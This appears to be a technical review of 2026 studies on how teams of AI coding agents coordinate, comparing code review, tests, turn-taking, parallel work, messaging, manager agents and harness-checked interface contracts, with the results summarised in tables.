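Barrak credits structured hand-offs with raising the score of three Claude agents on the programming questions from 61% to 98%. But in the structured version, the planner's answers were already 96% correct before any other agent checked them. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than review, perhaps the prompt or the format of the answers.

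### When review breaks working code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to return a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Extra cost per problem |
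|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 | $0.12 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 | $0.16 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 | $0.16 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a reviewer on the same model as the developer can sometimes help. But when it reviewed Claude's better drafts, it broke four times as many programs as it fixed. In one case, it replaced a working method of tracking a median with a new one that failed the tests. The prompt probably encouraged such rewrites because it had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. A reviewer without an editing tool can't break working code directly, but its comments may lead the developer to do so.

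Claude alone solved 106 problems at $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 104 at $0.44 each.

Rereading had a smaller effect on real repositories. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reread its own patches for 470 issues without running tests. It fixed seven and broke two, raising the number that passed from 380 to 385.

### What review costs

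A team can use more tokens on review than on writing the code. In the ChatDev runs that Salim and Khatoonabadi analysed, some stages didn't occur in all 30 programs, so the last column averages each stage's share of the text tokens over all 30.

| Stage | Programs in which it occurred | Average share of text tokens in those programs | Average over all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
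| Writing the first version | 30 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Completing unfinished code | 6 | 26.8% | 5.4% |
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 20.1% |

The team used about seven times as many text tokens on review as on writing the first version, and more than fourteen times as many as on testing. About half of the review tokens were input, while those for the first version were nearly all output and reasoning. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, review would therefore cost only about four times as much as writing the first version.

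Salim and Khatoonabadi call this the "Cost of Conversation", because the programmer and the reviewer keep passing the whole code back and forth. They didn't measure whether the programs improved. A single review uses far fewer resources. On the contest problems, it used between about two thirds and 1.3 times as many as writing the draft.

Paying for more reviewer agents may improve reviews only slightly. *Adversarial Review* scores agents' comments on 100 real code changes from 0 to 1 by comparing them with human reviewers' comments. One reviewer scored 0.495 and two scored 0.503. A reviewer paired with a critic scored 0.457 with one set of prompts and 0.533 with another, so the wording of the prompts mattered more than the extra agent.

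### The main benefit of a team, or a substitute for tests?

Some results support the use of checking roles. In *AgentForge* (2026), a team that repairs repositories, the tester and debugger together contributed the largest gains. In ChatDev, adding a check against the overall goal helped more than clarifying the role instructions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. But the evidence it calls most direct is the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70%, and SWE-bench measures how well agents write patches rather than how well they judge them.

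Sceptics can reply that AgentForge's tester and debugger run code, so their success supports testing rather than review. Many of the verification failures in MAST occurred even though the team had an agent assigned to check the work. And if a reviewer becomes reliable only once it has the results of good tests, as in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the harness could use those results directly.

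That reply is convincing for faults that a test already covers, but it doesn't explain the results of Shen, Zhang and Wang, because the wrong patches in their study had all passed the project's tests. Opus rejected half of those wrong patches and rarely rejected a correct one, at about ten cents a patch. They conclude that review complements tests and can't replace them. For the online shop, it would be sensible to run the existing tests first, then pay for one review by its most capable model, and have the tester turn each specific objection into a test before the developer changes anything.

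## Does it matter whether agents take turns or work at once?

Taking turns works much better than working at once when agents have to change the same code. In the most direct test, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents were given separate requests. Both requests were satisfied in 54% of cases when the second agent started from the first one's finished files, and in 16% when the agents worked at the same time, unaware of each other. The cost was about the same. The case for taking turns is weaker on ordinary tasks, and none of these studies tests short turns that interrupt an agent's work.

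### Requests that collide and requests that share an interface

The test comes from ParallACT, a 2026 benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues with 155 pairs of requirements for 11 real repositories. The first requirement in each pair is an existing task from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, and the second is something another programmer might have asked for independently. The researchers wrote 27 pairs by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the rest from those examples, and people reviewed each one.

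In 85 pairs, the requirements collide in the same code. In the online shop, one programmer might want `parse_date` to read French dates while another wants it to read times of day:

```
Original:       def parse_date(text):
French dates:   def parse_date(text, day_first=False):
Times of day:   def parse_date(text, with_time=False):
```

Each change works by itself, but both replace the first line, so Git reports a merge conflict. Keeping only one version loses the other feature. A joint solution needs both settings, and the rest of the function has to handle a French date followed by a time. One of the real pairs concerns Ansible, a program for managing servers. The first requirement is to make a check on variable names stricter, and the second is for the same function to accept names containing dots.

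In the other 70 pairs, the two pieces of code must share an interface, meaning the names and data formats they use to work together. Suppose one agent has to make the order form store the customer's country, and another has to make the delivery page use that country's date format. If the first agent's code stores "FR" and the second's looks for "France", the patches merge without a conflict, but French customers still see American dates.

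The researchers checked every pair by running tests on reference patches. In a colliding pair, each patch had to work alone, simply combining the two had to fail, and a joint solution had to exist. In an interface pair, the joint test had to fail with either patch alone and pass with both.

### One hand-off recovers most of the loss

The baseline is a single agent that receives both requirements. With one hand-off, the first agent finishes its requirement and the second starts from the resulting files. With four turns, the agents alternate, taking two turns each. In the parallel versions, both agents start from the original files, and Mediratta and colleagues try to combine their patches in three ways. They count the pair of requirements as solved if any of these works, which favors the parallel versions.

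Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 colliding and 35 interface tasks. The open-weight columns average six configurations on all 155 pairs. These configurations combine two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, with models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. Cost is relative to the single agent's and weights each text token roughly by its price.

| Arrangement | Colliding tasks solved, Opus | Colliding, open-weight | Interface tasks solved, Opus | Interface, open-weight | Cost with Opus, colliding / interface |
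|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| One hand-off | 54% | 60% | 77% | 71% | 1.18 / 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 52% | 80% | 70% | 1.88 / 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% | 1.17 / 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 19% | 60% | 58% | 1.14 / 1.21 |
| Parallel, free messages in a shared file | 20% | 24% | 63% | 66% | 1.42 / 1.43 |
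| Parallel, required checkpoints in a shared file | 22% | 27% | 71% | 64% | 1.63 / 1.43 |
| Parallel, required checkpoints with separate inboxes | 32% | 28% | 77% | 64% | 2.23 / 1.39 |
| Parallel, with messages and both requirements visible | 56% | 48% | 83% | 71% | 2.74 / 1.31 |

Opus solved significantly more colliding tasks with one hand-off than with unaware parallel work (p < 0.001). On interface tasks it solved 27 with the hand-off and 20 without, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.065). The open-weight results are more conclusive, because the hand-off did significantly better in all six configurations on both kinds of task. One hand-off did not differ significantly from the single agent, either for Opus or for the open-weight configurations taken together.

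A second turn for each agent didn't help. Opus solved two fewer colliding tasks and one more interface task with four turns than with a single hand-off, and costs were 59% and 33% higher, respectively. With the open-weight models, the extra turns nearly doubled the cost, and success on colliding tasks fell from 60% to 52%. That drop is statistically significant when all six configurations are pooled, but only one configuration shows a significant drop on its own.

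The parallel agents could mostly do their own jobs. In the unaware runs on colliding tasks, one Opus agent's patch passed its own tests in 68% of cases and the other's in 92%. When the agents could run the official tests for their own requirement, both figures rose to 98%, but joint success reached only 38%, so testing each part more thoroughly did not ensure that the parts worked together. A single agent with both requirements and the tests solved 98%.

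Single and parallel agents also failed in different ways. Single agents nearly always failed because their implementation was incorrect. In 58% of the parallel failures on colliding tasks, each patch worked alone but no combination of them did, and nearly all of these failures involved a merge conflict. On interface tasks, 53% of the failures were semantic conflicts, in which the patches merged but were inconsistent in a name, a function's arguments or the form of the data.

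A small model trained to resolve merge conflicts raised the open-weight models' average success rate for unaware agents on colliding tasks from 9% to 19%, but it helped Opus solve only one more task. Even the best parallel arrangement in which agents couldn't see each other's requirements did much worse than a single hand-off on colliding tasks.

### Later agents overwrite earlier work

With one hand-off, agents still fail nearly half of the colliding tasks, partly because the second agent removes the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues define an overwrite as a hand-off in which the receiving agent deletes at least half of the lines the previous agent just added. Overwrites made up 23% of hand-offs on colliding tasks and 5% on interface tasks. In the shop, for example, the agent that adds times of day might find an unfamiliar `day_first` setting and rewrite the function without it.

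The first agent's requirement passed its tests in 37% of runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of runs without one. The second agent's pass rate hardly changed. Both requirements passed in 26% of runs with an overwrite and 55% of runs without one. The definition of an overwrite compares only text, so it also counts cases where an agent replaced its predecessor's lines with a good joint design. The lower pass rates suggest that many overwrites were not of this kind.

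Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when agents could see the edit history, though the researchers had expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work. In the four-turn runs, agents with the history also more often restored code that the other agent had removed, in 39% of runs instead of 15%. Git makes this easy because a single command can bring back an earlier version of a file.

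Transcripts suggest why. Without the history, agents sometimes treated their predecessor's code as the program's normal behaviour and built on it. With the history, they could see that another agent had just written the code, and they often compared it with their own requirement and took it for a failed attempt at the same job.

The prompt may have encouraged this mistake. The second agent was told that another agent had already worked in the repository and that it should continue from there, but not that the other agent had a different request. A harness could easily add this fact and the first agent's requirement to the prompt, and the history might then do less harm. ParallACT doesn't test this for hand-offs.

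The order of the two agents also mattered for the open-weight models. They solved 60% of colliding tasks when the agent with the original SWE-Bench Pro task went first, and 46% when it went second. That agent passed its own tests about equally often in either position. The tests for the other agent's requirement passed in roughly three quarters of runs when that agent went second, but in only 55% when it went first. The original task may often require a larger rewrite, which would remove a small earlier addition, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The order made no significant difference for Opus.

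### Messages that arrive too late

Agents that work at the same time could avoid collisions by discussing them. In ParallACT, telling Opus agents that another agent existed produced no significant gain. Giving agents a message channel helped a little and cost more. Only one message arrangement helped Opus solve significantly more colliding tasks than unaware agents did. It used separate inboxes and required the agents to announce and reconcile their changes. With it, Opus solved 32% of the colliding tasks, at nearly twice the cost of a single hand-off, which solved 54%.

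Mediratta and colleagues analysed the messages between the Opus agents to find out what went wrong. Both agents sent messages in 94% of runs, and most agents sent their first message before editing anything. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn, so about a third of messages were never read, and only 21% to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

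The content of the messages was a smaller problem. Of the conversations about colliding tasks, 88% dealt with the code both agents had to change, and 59% reached a concrete agreement on names, data formats or who would edit what. These figures come from labels by Claude Sonnet 5, which had no access to the results and agreed with a person on 90% of a sample of 30.

On colliding tasks, 61% of the runs in which the agents reached an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. Two agents can agree on the right design for `parse_date` and then both write it. Git will report a conflict if their versions differ even in variable names or in single versus double quotation marks. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

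Deciding which agent edits the code they both need to change is more useful than agreeing on what it should look like. When each agent could see the other's requirement, the agents named an owner for that code in 85% of conversations about colliding tasks. Less than a fifth of these runs had merge conflicts, compared with about two thirds under the other message arrangements. With both requirements visible, 61% of runs with a named owner succeeded, compared with 29% of those without one.

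The second comparison is weaker than the percentages suggest, because there were only 48 such conversations, with 25 successes in 41 runs with an owner and 2 in 7 without. Agents may also find it easier to name an owner when the task is easier. In 15% of the conversations, one agent withdrew and the other did all the work, so the team was effectively a single agent that cost more to run.

### Tasks that nobody selected for conflict

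ParallACT measures what agents do when their requests conflict, not how often requests conflict. The researchers kept a colliding pair only if the two separate reference patches could not simply be combined, so a low score for unaware agents partly reflects this selection. They also tested only two agents at a time, each with its own request, whereas a team working on one request can divide it so that fewer changes overlap.

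In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents on 354 programming tasks sampled at random from five benchmarks. The agents were GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code. Each attempted every task twice, once as a single agent and once with permission to start helper agents that work at the same time. The study therefore compares parallel work with work by a single agent, not with several agents taking turns.

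The helpers often worsened results on short tasks. On 100 issues from SWE-bench, the share solved fell from 83% to 59% for Claude Code and from 77% to 59% for Kimi Code, and stayed at 71% for Codex. Results on longer tasks were mixed. When the agents wrote 26 whole repositories from descriptions, helpers raised Codex's score from 35% to 58% and Claude Code's from 58% to 65%, but lowered Kimi Code's from 58% to 46%. Li and colleagues report the clearest gains on long series of dependent changes. Across all the tasks, runs with helpers used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, depending on the agent.

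Parallel work often didn't save time either. Across the three coding agents and four of the benchmarks, the average run took longer with helpers in eleven of twelve comparisons. The lead agent has to divide the work, wait for the results and check that they fit together, which can take longer than doing the job alone.

In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing DNA sequences. The lead agent wrote the shared code, and after 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 helpers. It then waited for all of them to report back, but only two had done so when time ran out, and the lead never combined or tested the results. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. In the experiments by Samway and colleagues, collecting every report improved the teams' results, but this run shows that a rule to wait for every report also needs a deadline.

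Another comparison seems to contradict ParallACT, because the team that took turns did worst. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents write a financial ledger with at least 15 files. A separate copy of the model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three roles in sequence: requirements, design, code | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents in separate workspaces, files combined at the end | 0.456 | 12 |
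| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in one workspace, without coordination | 0.575 | 11 |
| Two agents in one workspace, with file claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

The sequence of roles differs from the turn-taking in ParallACT because two of the three agents wrote only documents, so no agent built on another's code. In four of the six runs, the last agent stopped after writing a one-file skeleton. Cho and Lee also excluded seven runs that crashed before producing any code. The low score is therefore fairly weak evidence against long preparation for a single programmer.

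The gap between the two agents that worked separately and the two that could claim files is more informative, and it is too large to be chance. With separate workspaces, one agent's version of a file could silently replace the other's. When agents could claim files, the harness refused a claim if the other agent already held the file. The agents then worked at the same time but took turns with each file, which is close to naming an owner in ParallACT. The advantage disappeared in larger teams, with three agents scoring 0.553 and four scoring 0.489. The reason is unclear.

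Merging is much easier when agents produce numbers instead of code, and the order of work then seems to matter less. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organising Claude Opus 4.6 agents that forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. All five had the same model, tools and basic prompt, though they could use different amounts of text. Forecasts were judged by their average squared error, called the Brier score, where lower is better. Three agents in sequence scored 0.153 at $0.36 per market, and the average of three independent agents scored 0.159 at $0.10. An orchestrator with specialists, a debate and a team that had to reach agreement scored 0.162, 0.170 and 0.181, respectively. None of the differences between designs was significant in paired tests, so the cheaper parallel design may be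 just as good. The sequence could also turn a weak early analysis into a confident forecast. For one sports bet, the other four designs had no useful information and answered 50%, while the sequence answered 25%, and the event happened. These results may not apply to code, because two versions of a function can't be averaged as forecasts can.

### One pass or several cycles

In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) had agents follow three sets of rules that software companies have long used to order their work. In Waterfall, the team goes through requirements, design, coding, testing and release once, in that order. The V-Model also runs in sequence but pairs each early step with its own kind of test, so one set checks the requirements and another checks the design. In Agile, the team repeats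 the whole series in short cycles, building on the code from the previous cycle.

Ha and colleagues built all three processes in MetaGPT and used them for 11 small projects, such as Tetris, an expense tracker and a QR code generator. They ran each project once with every combination of process and model, for a total of 132 runs. They call the four models GPT variants, but only GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano are from OpenAI, and the other two are DeepSeek models. The table shows medians.

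| Measure | Waterfall | V-Model | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tests that failed | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Code smells (signs of code that is hard to maintain) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Lines of code | 475 | 934 | 578 |
| Files | 13 | 19 | 37 |
| Running time | 118 seconds | 226 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Text tokens | 13,720 | 29,783 | 30,787 |

Agile's programs failed far fewer manual tests, but they took nearly four times as long as Waterfall's and had the most code smells. The paper's text gives different medians for text tokens: 16,142 for Waterfall, 39,630 for the V-Model and 30,408 for Agile. In both sets of figures, the V-Model used about as much text as Agile or more, so a larger token budget alone doesn't explain Agile's lower failure rate. The chance to correct earlier code may explain it.

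The evidence for this is weak, though. The difference in manual test failures, one of five measures that Ha and colleagues tested, only just reached significance (p = 0.041), and they call Agile's advantage in quality tentative. They also credit Agile because agent-written tests found the most bugs in its programs, but that could equally mean its programs had more bugs. With Waterfall, at least half of the programs failed every manual test, which suggests that the small models of early 2025 struggled with the projects themselves. The study had no single-agent baseline.

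### What this means for round-robin and token-based schedules

The single hand-off in ParallACT is essentially a token-based schedule for two agents, because each works until it ends its own turn. The four alternating turns correspond to a round-robin schedule in which each agent takes a whole turn, as in Swarms. On these tasks, the second round added a third or more to the cost with no detectable gain, so one uninterrupted turn for each agent is a sensible default when both have to edit the same code.

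The results for Agile seem to favour more rounds, but agents in the two studies have different reasons to take another turn. In Agile, they can use the next cycle to respond to what the tester found in the last one. In ParallACT, an agent that gets a second turn finds only that another agent has changed its files, and it may well change them back. An extra turn is probably worthwhile when the agent has something new to act on, such as a failed test or a specific objection from a reviewer.

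AutoDev's version of round-robin, which ends a turn after a set number of operations, is untested. ParallACT gives some reason to worry about it, because agents that mistake another agent's finished work for a failed attempt may be even more likely to do so when a quota has cut the work off halfway. Priority-based schedules are also untested, but turn order affected the open-weight models, which suggests that ranks could matter. Letting the agent with the larger rewrite go first might protect the smaller change.

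A team of a developer, a reviewer and a tester also differs from ParallACT's pairs. Its members share one request, and the reviewer may not be able to edit, in which case it can't overwrite anything. Taking turns might prevent fewer failures in such a team because fewer agents change the same lines.

Taking turns also takes longer, and ParallACT doesn't measure the added time. If every agent needs ten minutes, two agents in sequence take 20 minutes, but a hundred take almost 17 hours. For this reason, Mediratta and colleagues consider a fixed order impractical for a large company's repository. A harness could let most agents work at once and make only those whose changes would overlap take turns, but it would have to identify those agents before they start editing.

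## Why does code written by agents in parallel fail to fit together, and what helps?

When agents work at the same time, each one builds on a version of the code that the others are changing. Their patches then conflict, or merge but break the program. Messages between the agents have done little to prevent this. Results are better when one agent combines the patches, when the harness checks that agents keep to agreed interfaces, or when the team runs every agent's tests on the combined program.

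### Two agents with one feature each

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in 12 open-source libraries. They built pools of two to twelve related features, each around one of 34 real changes to these libraries, and any two features from the same pool make a task. They also wrote a joint solution for every pool that passes all the tests, so every task can be solved. In 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

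Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message the other agent at any time, and the harness adds the message to the recipient's prompt at the recipient's next step. After at most 100 actions per agent, the harness merges the two patches with Git. If the merge fails, a small trained model tries to resolve trivial conflicts, such as different indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

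Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features. The gap was largest on medium-difficulty tasks. On the hardest tasks, even a single agent rarely succeeded, so a pair couldn't do much worse.

Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 tasks from three of the pools. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently much easier than average. If each added agent brought its own feature, as in the main experiment, part of the fall is due to the extra work. Two features that each succeed 83% of the time give the 68.6% observed for pairs, and at the same rate three would give 57% and four 47%. The groups did clearly worse than that, so coordination problems do seem to grow with the number of agents. The test did not include one agent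 building three or four features alone, which would have settled whether they do.

### Agreeing where to edit but not what to build

Khatua and colleagues ran the same tasks without messages to find out whether messaging helped. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. But they didn't significantly raise success for any model, even though agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messaging.

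Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of agreement. Agents can avoid a merge conflict by agreeing on who edits which lines, but to produce a working program they also have to agree on what the code does. In the online shop, suppose one agent adds support for French dates to `parse_date` and another adds support for times of day. If they agreed that the first would edit lines 10 to 18 and the second lines 19 to 30, Git would merge their patches without a conflict. But the function would crash if the first agent's lines produced a date object and the second agent's lines treated it as text when adding the time. In one real run, two agents divided up the line numbers correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

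Early, specific messages were associated with fewer merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference appeared at seven of eight difficulty levels, so agents planning more on easy tasks doesn't fully explain it. In runs without conflicts, messages also contained more line numbers and file names, and agents sent more plans for each question they asked. Agents probably asked more questions when they were already having trouble, so a rule against questions wouldn't help.

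### Ignored plans and broken promises

Khatua and colleagues read 50 traces of failed pairs and assigned each failure one underlying cause:

| Cause | Share of the 50 failures | Example from the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent knows the other's plan but works as if it didn't exist | 42% | One agent says where it will insert a set of filters, and the other writes its code as if the filters won't be there |
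| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100 to 104 and reports it finished, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
| Communication: the agents never exchange the information they need | 26% | An agent asks which approach the other prefers and gets no answer |

In about three quarters of these failures, the agents had exchanged the relevant plan or promise, but at least one of them didn't act on it. The agents also couldn't see each other's files, so an agent that received a promise couldn't check it. The categories overlap somewhat, since an agent that ignores a plan may also have read it too late, as agents in ParallACT often did.

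In successful runs, agents sometimes made promises that were harder to misunderstand, though this was rare. They gave exact line ranges, confirmed with each other who would do what, or had one agent propose complete alternatives for the other to choose from.

Dividing closely related features between two workers causes agents more trouble than it has to, as a comparison with people shows. In the version of the study that Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The best models also failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature alone. Giving both features to a single agent avoids the problem altogether.

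### Newer models do better with a lead agent

CooperBench (2026) reports a May 2026 rerun of the benchmark's tasks with GPT-5.5 in Codex. It compares one agent with two kinds of pair. In the first, two equal agents share a Git repository and can fetch each other's work. In the second, one agent leads, and the pair has a shared task list and a scratchpad for exchanging code.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time | Merges with conflicts |
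|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s | None to merge |
| Two equal agents with shared Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s | 56% |
| A lead and a member | 61% | 4 min 23 s | 79% |

The team with a lead had more merge conflicts than the equal agents but still solved more tasks, because the lead was responsible for resolving conflicts. After the member finished, the lead typically worked for another two minutes, adding the member's patch to its own and rerunning the tests. Neither of the equal agents had this job, and when their patches conflicted, the harness tested only the first agent's patch, which lacked the other feature. In another 32% of the equal pairs' runs, the two patches were identical because the agents had fetched each other's work, leaving both with one feature and without the other.

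The team with a lead does only slightly better than a single agent. Sixteen of the team's runs have no result, and counting them as failures would make its success rate 60%. The lead is also a weak point. In 87% of the team's failures the tests couldn't run, usually because the combined patch didn't apply or broke the program when it loaded.

In a smaller test on 50 tasks, CooperBench reports that two agents with only a message channel solved 13, fewer than the 24 solved by one agent. Two agents with shared Git solved 28, and the lead's team solved 31. The lead's team solved only 15 without its scratchpad and 20 without its task list, but it solved 35 when a set of formal request-and-reply messages was removed.

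With messages alone, GPT-5.5 pairs still did about half as well as one agent, just as GPT-5 pairs had. The improvement since January therefore seems to come mainly from letting agents see each other's code. Differences of a few tasks mean little, though. In another run on 50 tasks, the order reversed, with the single agent solving 27 and the pair with shared Git 25. Shared Git also suits some agent programs better than others. CooperBench (2026) found that with a simpler program than Codex, one agent solved 56% of the tasks and two with shared Git solved 42%. Adding a task list brought the pair to 50%, and a lead brought it to 58%.

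### Patches that merge and then fail

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a semantic conflict that could happen in any online shop:

```
Agent A:  get_price keeps a copy of each price in memory
          update_price changes the price and deletes the old copy

Agent B:  bulk_update writes many new prices to the database
```

Suppose a shop saves a copy of an item's price when a customer looks at it. Agent A introduces a rule that every price change must delete that copy, but Agent B has no way of knowing about the rule. Agent B's new function then lowers the price of a viewed item from 100 to 80 in the database without deleting the copy, so the shop goes on showing 100. Each patch works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict.

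To measure how often semantic conflicts occur, Xia and colleagues collected 417 pairs of human-written changes to Django, where both changes in a pair edited at least one of the same files. Agents worked on the two changes separately, and the researchers counted a semantic conflict if a test passed with each patch alone but failed with both. This happened in one of 834 runs.

That is very rare, but it isn't the rate to expect in a real project. Xia and colleagues kept only pairs whose human-written patches merged cleanly. In a typical batch, about 36% of the candidates dropped out because the human patches conflicted. The remaining changes had also been reviewed, so people may already have made them compatible. Finally, a run counted only if each agent's patch passed its own tests.

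They then built tasks in which a conflict was almost certain. For each of 12 Django functions, they prepared a patch that renamed the function, added a required argument or changed what it returned. An agent that hadn't seen the patch wrote new code that used the function. The combined patches failed in 105 of 108 runs with GPT-5.5. When the agent received a short message describing the change, the combined patches worked in 89 of the 108 runs.

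Messages helped much more here than on the CooperBench tasks, probably because the agent had a complete and correct message before it started. A program wrote that message from the finished patch. Two agents working at the same time can't normally send such a message, because neither has finished. Xia and colleagues didn't test messages that agents write while they work.

Their first results had shown many more conflicts, for two reasons that could affect any team. Some agents had edited the test files, and the researchers had run both sets of tests on the merged program but only one set on each separate patch. If agent B's patch broke agent A's tests by itself, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like a conflict between the two patches. A team that doesn't run both sets of tests on each patch before merging may mistake an ordinary bug for a coordination failure.

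### A manager that orders the work

An agent doesn't need a message about the code it depends on if it can wait until that code exists. Geng and Neubig's *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* describes CAID, a team built around this idea. A manager agent works out which parts of the program depend on which others, and assigns each part only when everything that part depends on is in the main version. In the online shop, the manager would assign `parse_date` first. Once that function is in the main version, two engineer agents could adapt the order form and the delivery page at the same time, since neither page uses the other. The manager assigns files that depend on each other in a circle to the same engineer.

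Each engineer works in its own Git worktree and runs the relevant tests before it submits a patch. The manager then tries to merge the patch. If there is a conflict, the engineer who caused it has to fetch the current main version, resolve the conflict and submit again. The manager updates its plan after each merge and gives the engineer another part.

Geng and Neubig tested CAID on writing Python libraries, scored by the share of tests passed, and on reproducing research papers in code, scored by GPT-5 mini. CAID used four engineers for the libraries and two for the papers.

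| Model | Libraries, one agent | Libraries, CAID | Papers, one agent | Papers, CAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 10.5 | 36.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 45.4 |

CAID scored higher than a single agent in every case. The gains in the paper's summary, 14.7 points on libraries and 25.6 on papers, are for MiniMax, the model that gained most. The averages over the three models are 8 and 13 points. CAID also cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much and took longer in every case, despite the parallel work. The engineers can write code at the same time, but their patches have to be merged and tested one after another.

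Separate workspaces account for part of the gain, and instructions evidently don't replace them. When Geng and Neubig had Claude's engineers share one workspace, with the manager telling them to keep to different files, the score fell from 59.1 to 56.1 on libraries and from 63.3 to 55.5 on papers. The papers score was slightly below that of a single agent.

Results on libraries improved when the team grew from two engineers to four but declined with eight, partly because the manager split the work into pieces that were too closely related. Results also depend heavily on what the manager assigns. In two runs on the same library, the team passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, while one agent alone passed 17.4%. In the better team run, the manager had assigned an engineer to a file that most of the other code needed, but nobody worked on that file in the other run.

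### Agreements that the harness checks

A manager can't always put dependent work in order without making most of the team wait. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on dependent parts at the same time. It replaces all messages between workers with two kinds of structured record, and the harness makes sure that the agents use the information they share, rather than leaving this to them.

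The first is a finding, which a worker records and attaches to a piece of code. Suppose one worker discovers that `parse_date` returns nothing when the text is empty and attaches this finding to the function. Whenever another worker opens `parse_date`, the harness shows it the finding along with the code. With ordinary messages, the second worker would have had to remember a remark from forty steps earlier and notice that it now mattered. The worker that records a finding can also attach a small test, which the harness runs before passing the finding on.

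The other kind of record is a contract, which describes an interface. The worker responsible for `parse_date` could declare before writing it that the function takes a text and a `day_first` setting and returns a date object. The contract then has effects at three points:

```
Before the code exists:    the harness creates an empty version of parse_date,
                           so that other workers can already refer to it
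When the code arrives:     the harness compares it with the contract and
                           rejects it if, say, day_first is missing
When the contract changes: every worker that uses parse_date must read the
                           new version before it can finish
```

Xue and colleagues had three workers write whole repositories from descriptions, using five models and three benchmarks. AECP, the team with checked records, scored 0.521 on average, which means about 52% of the tests passed. This was 28.2% higher than the score of a team that had the same plan but exchanged free messages (about 0.41). A single agent scored 0.471, better than the team with free messages but worse than AECP. AECP used 46% more text tokens than the single agent.

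A third team of agents followed Geng and Neubig's design, with separate workspaces and a manager that merged the results. It scored about 0.48, hardly better than a single agent. Geng and Neubig's tests showed larger gains, but Xue and colleagues used mostly newer models and gave every team the same plan in advance. Much of CAID's advantage may therefore depend on the model and the planning.

The comparison between AECP and free messages is fairly well controlled, since only the way of communicating differs, but it doesn't show how much each kind of record contributes to the score. In runs on one benchmark, the harness used both kinds regularly, passing a finding to another worker in 84% of tasks and reporting a broken contract in 54%.

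The harness checks the code without running it, so it can find a missing argument but not a wrong calculation. It also wouldn't have found the outdated price in Xia and colleagues' example, because both functions kept to their interfaces and agent B violated a rule about behaviour instead.

AECP also helped only on larger jobs. In a single run of 104 tasks, an agent working alone scored best on the easy tasks and slightly better than AECP on the medium ones. When Xue and colleagues let the lead agent choose the team size, it gave 39 of the 104 tasks to a single worker. The average score stayed the same and the work took 19% less time.

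### Claims and locks

Agents can avoid simultaneous edits if each one claims a file or task and the others leave it alone. Whether this works depends on who enforces the claim and what the other agents do in the meantime. Claims helped in Cho and Lee's experiment, where the harness enforced them, but not on the CooperBench tasks, where they were only remarks in a conversation. CooperBench found merge conflicts in 81% of the runs in which agents declared early who owned what, and in 71% of the others.

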